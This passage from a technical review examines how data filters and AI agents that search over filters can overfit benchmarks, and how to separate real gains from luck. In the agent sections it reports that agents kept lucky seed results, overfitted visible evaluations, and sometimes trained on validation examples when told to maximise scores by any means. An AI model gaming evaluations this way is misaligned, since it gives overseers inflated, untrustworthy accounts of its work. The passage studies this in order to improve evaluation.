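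This filter was only moderately good alone, so Shechter and Carmon used the same procedure to learn a weighted sum of twelve scores, including the filter's own. They also replaced the usual cut-off with random sampling that favours high-scoring pairs. Each time the sampler draws a pair, it lowers that pair's score by a fixed penalty, so a smaller penalty makes the best pairs repeat more often. The table shows results on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, of which they could download 119 million.

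| Filter | ImageNet | ImageNet shifts | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier filter, same images | 38.1 | 31.0 | 37.8 |
| Weighted sum, top 20% | 35.9 | 29.4 | 37.1 |
| Weighted sum, penalty 0.15 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 |
| Weighted sum, penalty 0.25 | 39.5 | 30.9 | 37.8 |

With a penalty of 0.15, the filter beats the best earlier one by 2.0 points on ImageNet and 0.1 on ImageNet's harder variants, but trails it by 0.3 on the average of all 38 tasks. Replacing the 20% cut-off with sampling at that penalty also helped ImageNet much more than the average, adding 4.2 points to the first and 0.4 to the second. ImageNet and its six variants account for practically all of that 0.4, so the net change on the other 31 tasks was about zero.

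The best penalty therefore depends on the metric, and so does the best cut-off. Keeping the top 10% did better on ImageNet than keeping the top 20%, but worse on the average. Still, some of the improvement appears on both metrics. The best earlier filter relied on a model trained on private data. Among the earlier filters compared that used only public data, the highest scores were 34.2 on ImageNet and 35.2 on the average, and the new filter beats both by more than two points.

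When Shechter and Carmon trained the scoring model on 22 image tasks instead of ImageNet alone, the 38-task average stayed at 33.0. However, ImageNet supplied most of the images in that mixture. When they weighted all 22 tasks equally, the average fell to 31.1, perhaps because some tasks have only about a thousand training images and the model saw those too often.

A much cruder method produces the same split between target tasks and others. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, matched nothing but word frequencies. If Q(w) is the share of a benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share in the training text, their measure is the cross-entropy

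UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

which is lower when the training text often uses the benchmark's words. Their filter works out how much the measure would change if each document were left out, and discards the documents that raise it most. It has no notion of grammar, truth or good writing.

They aimed this filter at seven benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, and kept 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the documents in DCLM, an already filtered pool. At each retention rate they trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens, with three seeds. Average accuracy on the seven target tasks rose each time the filter tightened, by about 14 points for each bit of cross-entropy removed. On four other tasks, it fluctuated around the unfiltered score with no trend. Someone choosing the threshold by the seven target tasks would have confidently picked the strictest setting, even though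 results on the other four gave no reason to filter.

On FineWeb-Edu, keeping 20% of documents raised accuracy on the target tasks by 2.7 points with a smaller model and by 1.8 points with a model of 3.33 billion parameters. Accuracy on the four other tasks rose by 0.8 points with both models. With three seeds per data set, the standard error of that 0.8 is roughly 0.6 for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger. Perhaps a third of the gain carries over to other tasks, although the smaller model's result alone would be weak evidence that any of it does. The two groups of tasks share 60% of their word distribution, so the other tasks were not especially different from the target tasks.

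Leaked benchmark questions explain little of the effect. When Kim and colleagues deleted DCLM documents that shared a run of 13 words with the benchmarks, filtered again and retrained the smaller model, the gain fell from 4.1 points to 3.4. They also tested BETR with the same seven targets and found that it raised accuracy on those but lowered it on the other four, which independently supports Mizrahi and colleagues' result.

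In *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols*, Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026) entered a fine-tuning competition in which the organisers fixed the model and training recipe and entrants chose the data. They picked 1,000 examples, mainly from a collection that resembled LiveXivTQA, a benchmark of questions about scientific papers. The overall score rose from 38.4 to 46.0.

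LiveXivTQA has 7,913 of the competition's 16,640 questions, and accuracy on it rose from 56.8% to 74.5%. That increase alone added 8.4 points to the overall score, more than the total gain. Accuracy on the other 8,727 questions fell by about 1.5 points. The organisers had kept some benchmarks secret until the final evaluation. On one of these, Omni3DBench, accuracy fell from 34.8% to 32.6%, and on six sets of physics questions the rises and falls cancelled out.

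The narrow gain came from the choice of source, and the difficulty threshold made it a little less narrow. Shin and colleagues later tested the threshold separately. They asked the base model each question 16 times, kept questions it got right at most eight times, and compared fine-tuning on 1,000 of these with fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from the same collection. The threshold raised the overall score from 47.5 to 49.1. About two-thirds of that increase came from OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in mathematics and physics, where accuracy was 11.2% with random examples and 14.4% with the threshold. The base model had scored 13.4%, so much of the threshold's benefit there was to undo the loss from fine-tuning on random examples.

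### Does the filter find better text?

A gain on new tasks suggests that a filter's benefit is general, but it doesn't mean that the text it keeps is better in any absolute sense. Nait Saada and colleagues asked why stricter classifier filters could raise accuracy on ARC-Easy while making the model worse at predicting the trusted documents used to define quality.

The answer lies in what the classifier measures. Write p_H(x) for the probability of a document among the trusted texts and p_L(x) for its probability in the web pool. A perfect classifier, trained on equal numbers of both, gives the score

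s(x) = p_H(x) / (p_H(x) + p_L(x))

which depends only on the ratio p_H(x)/p_L(x). Suppose one document is twice as probable among the trusted texts as in the pool, and another is much rarer in both but ten times as probable among the trusted texts. The filter ranks the rarer document higher. It favours text that is unlike the ordinary web, even where that text is not typical of the trusted set.

To test this account, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one trusted set, a collection of scientific writing, into ten groups by the classifier's scores. As the filter tightened, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring groups and sharply worse at predicting the lowest-scoring ones. The top groups were also closest to ARC-Easy in an embedding space, so the filter had picked out the part of the trusted set that resembled the benchmark. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the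 top tenth of the collection improved its ARC-Easy score, but fine-tuning on the whole collection did not.

They also scrambled the word order in some documents to create a comparison in which quality was known. Models trained on cleaner text did better even at predicting scrambled text, because clean text is easier to learn from. Classifier-filtered data showed no such pattern. The filter seems to select a style or subject that happens to suit the benchmarks, while also removing a good deal of noise. Most of these experiments used models of 350 million parameters and one benchmark, so they are better evidence of how the filter works than of how much it would help on other tasks or larger models.

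Mizrahi and colleagues' larger-scale results are compatible with this. DCLM-Baseline and the BETR filter aimed at the 39 benchmarks agreed on only 32% of their top documents, yet the models trained on their selections scored almost the same on both sets of tasks. The two BETR filters agreed on 47% and produced models with different strengths. These results suggest that there is no single best tenth of the web, because good filters should then have chosen mostly the same documents.

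A filter can also raise a score by giving the model early training on the kind of task in the test. In a 2024 study, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed measuring this effect by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. Language models released after November 2023 did better on MMLU and GSM8K than older models with the same pretraining compute, but that advantage largely vanished after this fine-tuning.

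A curator can do the same with a filter by fine-tuning both the baseline model and the model trained on filtered data on the same practice questions, then comparing them again. If the lead disappears, the filter had mostly supplied practice that fine-tuning can provide more easily. A lead that remains is harder to dismiss, though it may still be specific to the test's subject matter. If users will never fine-tune the model, the curator may still reasonably value the early practice.

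After 140 billion tokens, Mizrahi and colleagues' unfiltered RefinedWeb model scored 27.4 on MMLU, barely above guessing, while the DCLM-Baseline model scored 52.8. Part of that difference could come from learning to answer with a letter. But on a version of MMLU that scores the text of each answer, DCLM-Baseline still had a compute multiplier of 5.7 over no filter, so familiarity with the format cannot be the whole explanation.

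### Longer training and larger models

The table shows how a filter's lead over unfiltered data on the ten benchmarks changed in the same experiments when models of one size were trained on ten times as many tokens, up from 140 billion.

| Filter and pool | Lead at 140 billion tokens | Lead at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline, RefinedWeb | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| BETR aimed at the 39, RefinedWeb | 4.9 | 1.7 |
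| BETR aimed at the ten, RefinedWeb | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline, Nemotron-CC | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| BETR aimed at the 39, Nemotron-CC | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| BETR aimed at the ten, Nemotron-CC | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Every lead fell by about half or more. Repeated runs differ by only about a quarter of a point, so chance can't explain the drops. The leads shrank partly because MMLU contributed 2.5 points of DCLM-Baseline's initial 5.0-point lead, and the unfiltered model rose from 27.4 to 54.6 on MMLU with longer training. Accuracy also rises more slowly as models improve, so the same saving in compute adds fewer points later. The saving is still substantial. BETR's best RefinedWeb model reached 62.3 with 140 billion tokens, while the unfiltered model needed 1.4 trillion to reach 63.3.

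The ranking of the filters changed less between short and long runs than the size of their leads did. On Nemotron-CC, the ranking was the same at both lengths. On RefinedWeb, two filters swapped places, DCLM-Baseline and the BETR version aimed at the 39, but they were never more than 0.2 points apart. A short run can therefore identify the better filter but greatly overstate how many points it will add in a long run.

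A threshold is less portable than a ranking of filters, because the best threshold itself moves. Mizrahi and colleagues tried keeping 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC across their range of model sizes, and fitted the relation

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is training compute in floating-point operations. It gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations, 13% at 10²² and 22% at 10²³. Doubling the retention rate takes sixteen times the compute. On RefinedWeb the best rate rose more slowly, with an exponent of 0.14, and reached only 10% at 10²³. The largest models behind these fits used about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the figures for 10²³ are extrapolations. Mohri and colleagues' finding that eventually no filter works best points the same way.

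Li and colleagues' sweep of fastText thresholds also used about 6 × 10²¹ operations per run. As a rough illustration, the RefinedWeb relation would put the best retention rate near 7% for runs of that size and near 10% for a run twenty times as long. Nobody has shown that the relation applies to their classifier. If it did, their filter, which kept 10% of the data, would have been slightly too loose for the sweep and about right for the final model.

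Strict filters also leave too little text for long training runs. A curator who keeps a fraction k of a pool of D tokens and trains on T tokens goes through the data T/(kD) times. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is about 630 billion tokens, while production models typically train on more than 15 trillion. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 24 passes over the top 10%, compared with 8 over the top 30%. A sweep on a proxy model would not reveal this problem, because even the top 3% contains more than the 140 billion tokens used for training.

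Repetition is not the reason for the trend that Mizrahi and colleagues measured, however. Their longest runs in that experiment used 152 billion tokens, and the 3% filter leaves about 190 billion, so no model saw a document twice. Larger models apparently get more out of varied text, even if it is noisier. Nor does repetition explain why the leads in the table shrank. The Nemotron-CC models went through their filtered text about twice in the long run, while the RefinedWeb models had 2.4 trillion tokens to draw on, and the leads shrank on both. (RefinedWeb does contain many near-duplicates, so its models may have seen more repetition than the token count suggests.)

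With images, repetition is built into the benchmark, and the best amount depends on the size of the pool. Shechter and Carmon did not use DataComp's smallest pool until the end of their project. On that pool, the weighted sum of scores they had learned on the larger pool scored 7.2 on ImageNet and 18.5 on the average, ahead of the previous bests of 6.4 and 18.2. But the best penalty for repeats was about 0.5 on the small pool, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 on the larger one, and retuning it raised the ImageNet score to 8.0 without changing the average.

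A small sweep can also mislead because of the learning rate. The best learning rate depends on the data, but curators usually train every candidate with the same one, for fairness. Wang and colleagues showed that a slight change in that rate can reverse a ranking. They point out that a company will tune the learning rate for whichever data set it finally uses, so data sets should be compared with each at its own best rate. Because tuning for every candidate takes a lot of compute, they suggest training proxy models with a much lower learning rate than usual. Across 23 data recipes, rankings from such runs agreed closely with those from larger models with tuned settings. Mizrahi and colleagues used one learning rate for every model and filter in their scaling experiments, so part of the trend towards looser filters could in principle depend on that choice.

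Tests on very large models can also be hard to interpret because they lack a control run. Kim and colleagues continued training a 30-billion-parameter model on either 2 trillion tokens of the usual mixture or 200 billion tokens of a mixture whose web text they had filtered. MMLU rose from 71.2 to 75.6 with the usual mixture and to 74.3 with the filtered one. Getting 70% of the improvement from a tenth of the text is impressive, but they did not train a model on just 200 billion tokens of the usual mixture, which might have produced much of the same improvement.

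Results can also change between models of similar size. Shin and colleagues set their difficulty threshold with one model's answers, then used it to choose data for three others. Compared with random examples, the chosen data raised the overall score from 18.2 to 23.3 for Molmo-7B and from 31.4 to 32.7 for Phi-4, but lowered it from 31.6 to 30.7 for Gemma3-4B. They describe these runs as robustness checks that were not fully repeated, so the two smaller differences may be noise.

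### Telling the causes apart

When a threshold wins a small sweep and then disappoints on a large model, it is tempting to conclude that the original win was luck. A narrow fit to the benchmark is not the obvious suspect, because the larger model faces the same tasks. The remaining explanations predict different results if the curator changes one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
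|---|---|---|
| Luck in the sweep | Retrain the winner and its rivals at the original size with new seeds | The lead shrinks without any change of scale |
| A different optimum at scale | Repeat the sweep at several sizes, with no repeated text | The best threshold moves steadily in one direction |
| Repeated text | Keep the threshold and the model, and filter a larger pool | The lead returns |
| An unsuitable learning rate | Tune the learning rate separately for each threshold | The ranking changes |

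The seed test should come first because it takes only small runs and the other tests are hard to interpret without it. If the filter's lead in the small runs was only seed noise, scale isn't needed to explain why larger models don't show it.

A curator can test the effect of repetition on a small model by shrinking the pool in proportion to the training run. If the planned run will train for 15 trillion tokens on the top 10% of a 6.3-trillion-token pool, a proxy run of 15 billion tokens should use the top 10% of a random 6.3-billion-token sample. Both runs then make about 24 passes over the filtered text. Repetition may not affect small and large models equally, but the proxy run will at least include it.

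Separating luck in the sweep from an effect of scale can take many runs. Suppose a threshold leads its nearest rival by 1.2 points in the sweep and by 0.2 on the large model, and the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.6 at both sizes. Four new seeds for each threshold at the small size give a lead of 0.5. This suggests that 0.7 points of the original lead were luck and that the remaining drop of 0.3 might be an effect of scale. The standard error of the new lead is 0.6 × √(2/4), or about 0.4, so that 0.3 could easily be noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 would take 32 seeds for each threshold. The large comparison is noisier still if it rests on one run of each threshold, because the difference then has a standard deviation of 0.85, and the threshold's failure at scale may be due to chance alone.

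## What happens when AI agents search over many filters?

AI agents that search over filters find better training data, but some of their reported gains are no larger than luck would produce. The reliability of a reported gain depends largely on whether the developers measured it with the same score that guided the search.

An *agent* here is a language model that can write and run code. It writes a program that selects training data, a fixed procedure trains a model on that data and scores the model, and the agent uses the score to revise the program. A person running a sweep does much the same, but an agent can repeat this cycle hundreds of times and change any part of the filter, not only a threshold. Because each proposal depends on earlier scores, the search is an *adaptive choice*.

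Three systems from 2026 handle the scores differently. CURATION-BENCH, from *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests AI agents that search over filters. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) searches over ways of selecting pretraining text. *MetaCurate* filters recorded attempts by coding agents.

| System | Candidates | Score that guides the search | Score that the developers report |
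|---|---|---|---|
| CURATION-BENCH | 10 per session | average of eight benchmarks | best score of the session on the same eight |
| AutoData | 600 for each of two metrics | validation loss or CORE, on a small model | both metrics, on models of five sizes |
| MetaCurate | up to 3 in each of 12 rounds | agreement with a judge model | software-repair benchmark, and agreement on unused data |

### What ten tries achieve without skill

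In the main CURATION-BENCH task, the agent picks 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000, most of them conversations about images. The system fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, on those examples. It then gives the agent the model's score on each of the eight benchmarks and the average. An automatic check blocks selections that contain too many of the benchmark questions, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain large gains.

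Kang and colleagues also trained models on ten random subsets of the same size. The models averaged 31.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the best scored 32.5. Picking the best of ten random subsets therefore produced an apparent gain of 0.6 over the average. The expected-maximum formula predicts a gain of 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.46. The best score would vary by about 0.18 from one set of ten to the next, so the two figures agree well enough.

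The agents' scores are averages over three sessions, each represented by its best cycle:

| Agent | Score | Gain over average random subset | Gain over best of ten | Share of the larger gain that ten random tries match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 33.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 33% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 33.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 67% |

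Ten tries without skill could account for up to a third of the best agent's gain and up to two-thirds of the weakest agent's. The share may be lower if an agent's ten selections differ in merit. Kang and colleagues report both comparisons, which is more than most papers do. But even the remaining 1.2 points were measured on the eight benchmarks whose scores the agent read after every cycle, and the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain would carry over to other tasks.

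The same asymmetry affects comparisons with methods that people designed. LESS, which estimates how much each training example helps on the target tasks, averaged 33.6 over three ordinary runs. The best agent's 33.7 is an average of session maximums, so the higher score isn't evidence that the agent's selections were better. LESS needed about as much compute to make its selection as ten cycles of the agent, though.

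Some of the agents' other results are harder to attribute to luck. On DataComp's smallest image pool, Claude Code averaged 16.6 over the 38 tasks, against 14.7 for the top 30% by CLIP score. That filter originally scored 17.3, before a third of the images disappeared. The standard deviations are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so choosing the best of ten tries would add about half a point by luck, much less than the lead of 1.9. But in each of three further tests, two with other models and one with another pool, the agent gained only 0.4 points over random data. If the noise there is similar, the best of ten random subsets would do as well.

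Kang and colleagues also lengthened the sessions from 10 cycles to 50 and found that average outcomes kept improving. Some improvement is inevitable because a session's best score cannot fall as the session goes on. With noise of 0.3, luck raises the best score among 50 equally good selections by 0.68 points on average, compared with 0.46 for ten. A fair comparison would set the 50-cycle result against the best of 50 random subsets.

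### Accepted steps smaller than the noise

One published session makes the problem visible. Claude Code kept a change whenever the score beat the previous best, which happened in five of ten cycles:

| Cycle | Change | Score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | random subset | 32.38 | |
| 1 | balance the sources, drop text-only examples | 33.06 | +0.68 |
| 4 | take equal numbers from each image source | 33.23 | +0.17 |
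| 6 | take slightly more from one source | 33.63 | +0.40 |
| 8 | take more examples that involve reading text | 33.70 | +0.07 |
| 10 | take more from two question-answering sources | 33.74 | +0.04 |

If each score has a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.42. Only the first step is larger than that. In the last accepted step, the score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, fell from 34.1 to 30.0 while other scores rose. The average rose by only 0.04, but that was enough under a rule that accepts any increase.

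All ten of the agent's selections average 33.1, which is 1.2 points above the average random subset. Unlike the best score, this average was not picked for being high, so it is good evidence of skill. The agent's typical selection was better than random on these benchmarks. The winning selection scored 0.7 points above the agent's average, through some mixture of luck and real differences between the selections.

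In two other sessions, the agents repeated their best selection rule with a new random draw of examples. Codex's score fell from 33.27 to 32.40. The score for Claude Code, which was instructed to justify each change with evidence, fell from 33.12 to 32.32. Their gains over the average random subset shrank from 1.4 and 1.2 points to 0.5 and 0.4. Selection bias predicts such drops, but two cases are not many.

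The agents discarded the repeats because the scores were not new records, and kept the lucky first scores. An average of the two draws would have been a better guide, and the second draw alone a fairer one. Both agents then made small changes to the same rules and finished with even higher scores, 33.53 and 33.32. The 33.32 came from moving 200 of the 10,000 examples from one source to another.

Kang and colleagues list "optimizing random seeds" and "overfitting visible evals" among the agents' common failures. They suggest fixed seeds, paired comparisons and hidden evaluations as remedies, and recommend that anyone building on the work keep held-out tests.

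Their highest score came from a session in which the agent had to adapt a published method in every cycle. The first five attempts scored between 31.5 and 32.0, no better than random subsets. Then the agent tried selecting examples that the untrained model found hard to predict. Three versions of this idea scored 33.70, 33.71 and 33.72, and a fourth, which also removed the examples with the most extreme losses on the answers, scored 34.86. The near-identical results from three separate training runs make the basic idea credible, but the extra 1.1 points behind the headline figure of 34.9 come from a single run.

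### AutoData's 1,200 recipes

Meng and colleagues started from ClimbMix, a collection of 400 billion tokens of web text that its makers had already filtered and rebalanced. Every recipe had to select the same number of documents, about 2.6% of the pool. To score a recipe, they trained four models of 125 million parameters, each with a different seed, on one sample of the documents it selected.

Three language models wrote 1,200 recipes in total. Half came from searches guided by CORE and half from searches guided by *validation loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text held back from the same pool. Meng and colleagues took the best recipe from each half and trained models of five sizes on the data it selected, with three runs at each size.

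Averaging four seeds reduces the noise, but 600 tries leave plenty of room for luck. At the smallest size, CORE typically varies between runs by about 0.007, so an average of four runs has noise of about 0.003. If all 600 recipes were equally good, the winner would look roughly 0.010 better than it is. The later runs on larger models are therefore the more useful test. The table gives CORE, on its scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation over three runs:

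| Parameters | Random | Tuned on CORE | Gain | Tuned on validation loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.1041 ± 0.0125 | 0.1142 ± 0.0023 | +0.0101 | 0.1037 ± 0.0030 | −0.0004 |
| 286 million | 0.1403 ± 0.0034 | 0.1430 ± 0.0094 | +0.0027 | 0.1568 ± 0.0021 | +0.0165 |
| 537 million | 0.2053 ± 0.0065 | 0.2009 ± 0.0015 | −0.0044 | 0.1959 ± 0.0004 | −0.0094 |
| 897 million | 0.2364 ± 0.0011 | 0.2389 ± 0.0072 | +0.0025 | 0.2372 ± 0.0084 | +0.0008 |
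| 1.3 billion | 0.2609 ± 0.0058 | 0.2727 ± 0.0128 | +0.0118 | 0.2647 ± 0.0085 | +0.0038 |

The recipe tuned on CORE gains an average of 0.003 over the four sizes not used in the search, with a standard error of about 0.003. The other recipe, for which CORE is a held-out metric, gains an average of 0.002 over all five sizes, with a standard error of about the same size. Neither gain is distinguishable from zero.

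The reported deviations may also be too small. The second recipe gains 0.0165 at one size and loses 0.0094 at the next, and both differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. If the three runs at each size used the same selected documents, the deviations omit the variation due to which documents the recipe drew.

Validation loss is a much steadier metric. Here a positive number means that the recipe predicted held-back text better than random selection did, in bits per byte:

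| Parameters | Deviation between random runs | Tuned on CORE | Tuned on validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.0002 | −0.0045 | +0.0009 |
| 286 million | 0.0003 | +0.0003 | +0.0004 |
| 537 million | 0.0002 | +0.0015 | +0.0004 |
| 897 million | 0.0004 | +0.0012 | −0.0003 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.0011 | −0.0009 | −0.0010 |

The recipe tuned on validation loss does best at the model size used in the search, and its advantage shrinks and then reverses as the models grow. Luck in the original scores would not produce a steady decline. The decline looks more like the moving optimum that Mizrahi and colleagues measured for retention rates, although the recipe's deficit at the largest size is within the noise.

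Meng and colleagues state that AutoData beats the baselines on CORE at every size except 537 million parameters. That is true only if we take the better score of AutoData's two recipes at each size, while each baseline has only one score. The recipe tuned on CORE beats the baselines at three sizes, but at 286 million parameters it trails two of the older methods, and only the other recipe beats them all.

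The claim that AutoData has the best validation loss at the four smaller sizes depends on the same switch between recipes. The recipe tuned on validation loss has the best loss at the two smallest sizes, and the recipe tuned on CORE has the best loss at the next two. Used alone, each recipe does worse than random selection at one of the four sizes. A curator must choose one recipe before training a large model, so combining the results of two recipes overstates what that curator can expect.

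Meng and colleagues report that the CORE gains are not statistically significant, which they call a limitation. They also note that validation loss at the largest size is about the same as for the default data.

The small gains are unsurprising because both winning recipes stay close to random sampling. One draws a third of its documents at random and picks each of the rest as the best of three, after adding random noise to the scores. The other draws half at random. Two stricter methods, a version of Li and colleagues' fastText classifier and a filter based on perplexity, gave a higher validation loss than random selection on this pool at all five sizes. If text has already been filtered well, searching for a better filter may not help much.

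### A search without training runs

*MetaCurate* describes a search that trains no models until the filter is finished. A judge model compares two recorded attempts at a coding task and picks the better training example. A filter's agreement score is the share of these pairs that the filter ranks the same way the judge does.

The system splits the attempts into three separate groups. The agent can study the filter's mistakes on the first group, along with the judge's reasons. The system uses 5,674 pairs from a second group of 220 attempts to decide whether a revised filter replaces the current one. The agent cannot read these attempts or the verdicts on them. The search does not use the third group, which also has 220 attempts.

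| Round | Agreement, selection pairs | Agreement, unused attempts | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.830 | 62.4 |
| 6 | 0.851 | 0.839 | 62.0 |
| 9 | 0.856 | 0.844 | 63.3 |
| Final | 0.912 | 0.896 | 64.0 |

From round 3 to the end, agreement rose by 0.067 on the selection pairs and by 0.066 on the unused attempts, so almost none of that improvement came from overfitting to the selection pairs. Agreement was 0.012 to 0.016 higher on the selection pairs throughout, either because they are slightly easier or because some overfitting happened in the first three rounds.

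The rule for accepting a revision probably helped. It counts only disputed pairs, which one filter orders correctly and the other does not. If a new filter wins 60 of 100 disputed pairs, its lead is two standard deviations, and the rule requires somewhat more when several candidates compete in a round. The system then scores the leading candidate again with fresh calls to the language model and accepts it only if it wins a second time. The CURATION-BENCH agent, by comparison, accepted a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation. MetaCurate cautions that its threshold does not guarantee any particular error rate, because the pairs share attempts and the search uses them repeatedly.

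Comparing the filter with the judge on attempts the search did not use can show whether the filter's score was luck. It cannot show whether the judge's verdicts are sound, because the same judge supplies them. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark kept out of the search, provides a separate test. Models trained on 1,000 attempts chosen by the final filter solved 64.0% of its problems, compared with 61.7% for models trained on 1,000 random attempts. With a second pool of attempts, the figures were 56.5% and 52.9%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the benchmark has only 500 problems and the reported deviations come from evaluating one trained model three times. A rival method that trains a model for every candidate filter could test only three candidates at 3.5 times the cost, and scored 62.7% and 53.6% on the two pools.

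### Gaps between validation and test in other research agents

When agents enter machine-learning competitions, the entry with the best validation score is not always the best on the test set. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), validation scores identified which of two solutions did better on the test set 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing an agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score raised its medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. That increase overstates the harm of choosing by validation score, because it includes selection bias on the test set.

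Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labeled data three ways, with 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final entry. The agents never saw the labels in the last two parts and could not report their own scores. With these precautions, the agents' entries kept improving as the search went on, beating 81.5% of human entries on average after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. The researchers conclude that what earlier work called overfitting was mostly noisy evaluation, including bugs that inflated scores and data splits that changed from one candidate to the next. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) also tried a hidden validation split, but had too few runs for strong conclusions.

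*FML-bench* (2026) defines a signed gap, which is validation gain minus test gain, and an absolute gap, which ignores the sign. It tabulates the absolute gap. Noise alone makes the average absolute gap positive, so only the signed gap can reveal overfitting.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) provide the most reassuring evidence in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They let agents develop models for eight data sets, sometimes for several hundred cycles, and compared validation scores with scores on data the agents never saw. When the agents received only a score after each cycle, the two scores stayed close on all eight data sets. When the agents learned only whether a model had beaten the previous best, the gaps on five classification tasks were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

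The same agents overfitted badly under other conditions. Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves, told them to maximize the validation score by any means, and on several tasks made the validation set smaller or its labels noisier. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. The agents had often trained on the validation examples.

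The results were good under ordinary conditions partly because the winning strategies were simple. A fresh agent that had no access to the validation data, and received a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens, came within 5% of the original result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A description that short can contain little information about particular validation examples. The validation sets for the seven tasks other than language modelling also had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, so the choice of questions added little noise to the scores.

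These agents barely overfitted, while the repeated selections in CURATION-BENCH lost most of their gain, even though both kinds of agent saw only scores. The results differ because the researchers made different comparisons. Bertran and colleagues tested each trained model on two sets of examples, so the luck of its training run affected both scores. A curator who wants the filter rather than the model will train again and lose that luck. A small gap between validation and test scores therefore does not show how much of the winner's lead would survive retraining.

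## What does the theory of adaptive data analysis guarantee?

The theory of adaptive data analysis provides limits on how wrong a score can be when someone keeps reusing the same test questions, even if every choice depends on earlier scores. With 10,000 questions, some of these limits are tight enough to confirm a gain of several points from filtering, but with 1,000, most are too loose to help a curator. The limits cover only the noise from sampling questions, so adding more questions doesn't remove run-to-run noise or task-specific gain.

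### Fixed sweeps and adaptive searches

A sweep is fixed in advance if the curator lists every threshold before seeing any score. For a single model chosen without the test, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, applies. The probability that the model's accuracy on n random questions lies more than ε from its true accuracy is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, add this probability up over k models:

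P(any of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)), so the worst error grows slowly with k, like √(ln k / n). With 1,000 questions, the limit is 5.5 points for 10 thresholds and 6.7 points for 200. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The calculation fails for an adaptive choice, because later models depend on the test questions through the earlier scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), which founded the field, observes that exact scores are then unreliable. The number of test examples, n, may have to grow in proportion to the number of scores released, k, which corresponds to an error of about √(k/n).

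Blum and Hardt describe an attack that reaches this rate. Someone submits k random answer sheets for a true-or-false test, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote of the kept sheets. By luck, the kept sheets match the answer key slightly more than half the time, and voting combines these small advantages. The final sheet scores about 0.23√(k/n) above one half, where n is the number of questions. With 200 sheets and 1,000 questions, it scores about 60%, while the luckiest single sheet would average about 54%. Both would score 50% on fresh questions.

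### A classifier built from pure noise

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example has 10,000 attributes of random noise and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%.

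The analyst measures each attribute's correlation with the label, first on the training set and then on the holdout. An attribute passes if the two correlations have the same sign and both exceed one standard deviation of chance variation. The analyst then adds up as many as 500 of these attributes, giving each the sign of its correlation, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets.

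That figure follows from the selection rule. About 5% of the useless attributes, or 500 of the 10,000, pass both checks by luck. On average, each has a correlation of 0.015 with the holdout labels, which is 1.5 standard deviations. Adding the 500 together shifts their sum towards the correct holdout label by 7.6, about a third of the sum's standard deviation of √500, or about 22. The sum therefore gives the right label 63% of the time.

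The holdout set failed because the analyst used it twice, once to choose the attributes and once to judge the result. A curator does something similar by keeping every small filter change that happens to raise a benchmark score, then reporting the final score on the same benchmark. But changing a filter alters thousands of answers, and the curator can't control them individually, so an ordinary search should overfit far less than these constructions.

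### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called *Thresholdout* that makes a holdout set reusable. The analyst may do anything with the training set but can consult the holdout set only through the algorithm. A query is any quantity that has a value between 0 and 1 for each example, such as whether a model answers correctly. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set a tolerance T, a noise level and a budget B. Add random noise to T.
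2. For each query, compute its average on the training set and on the holdout set.
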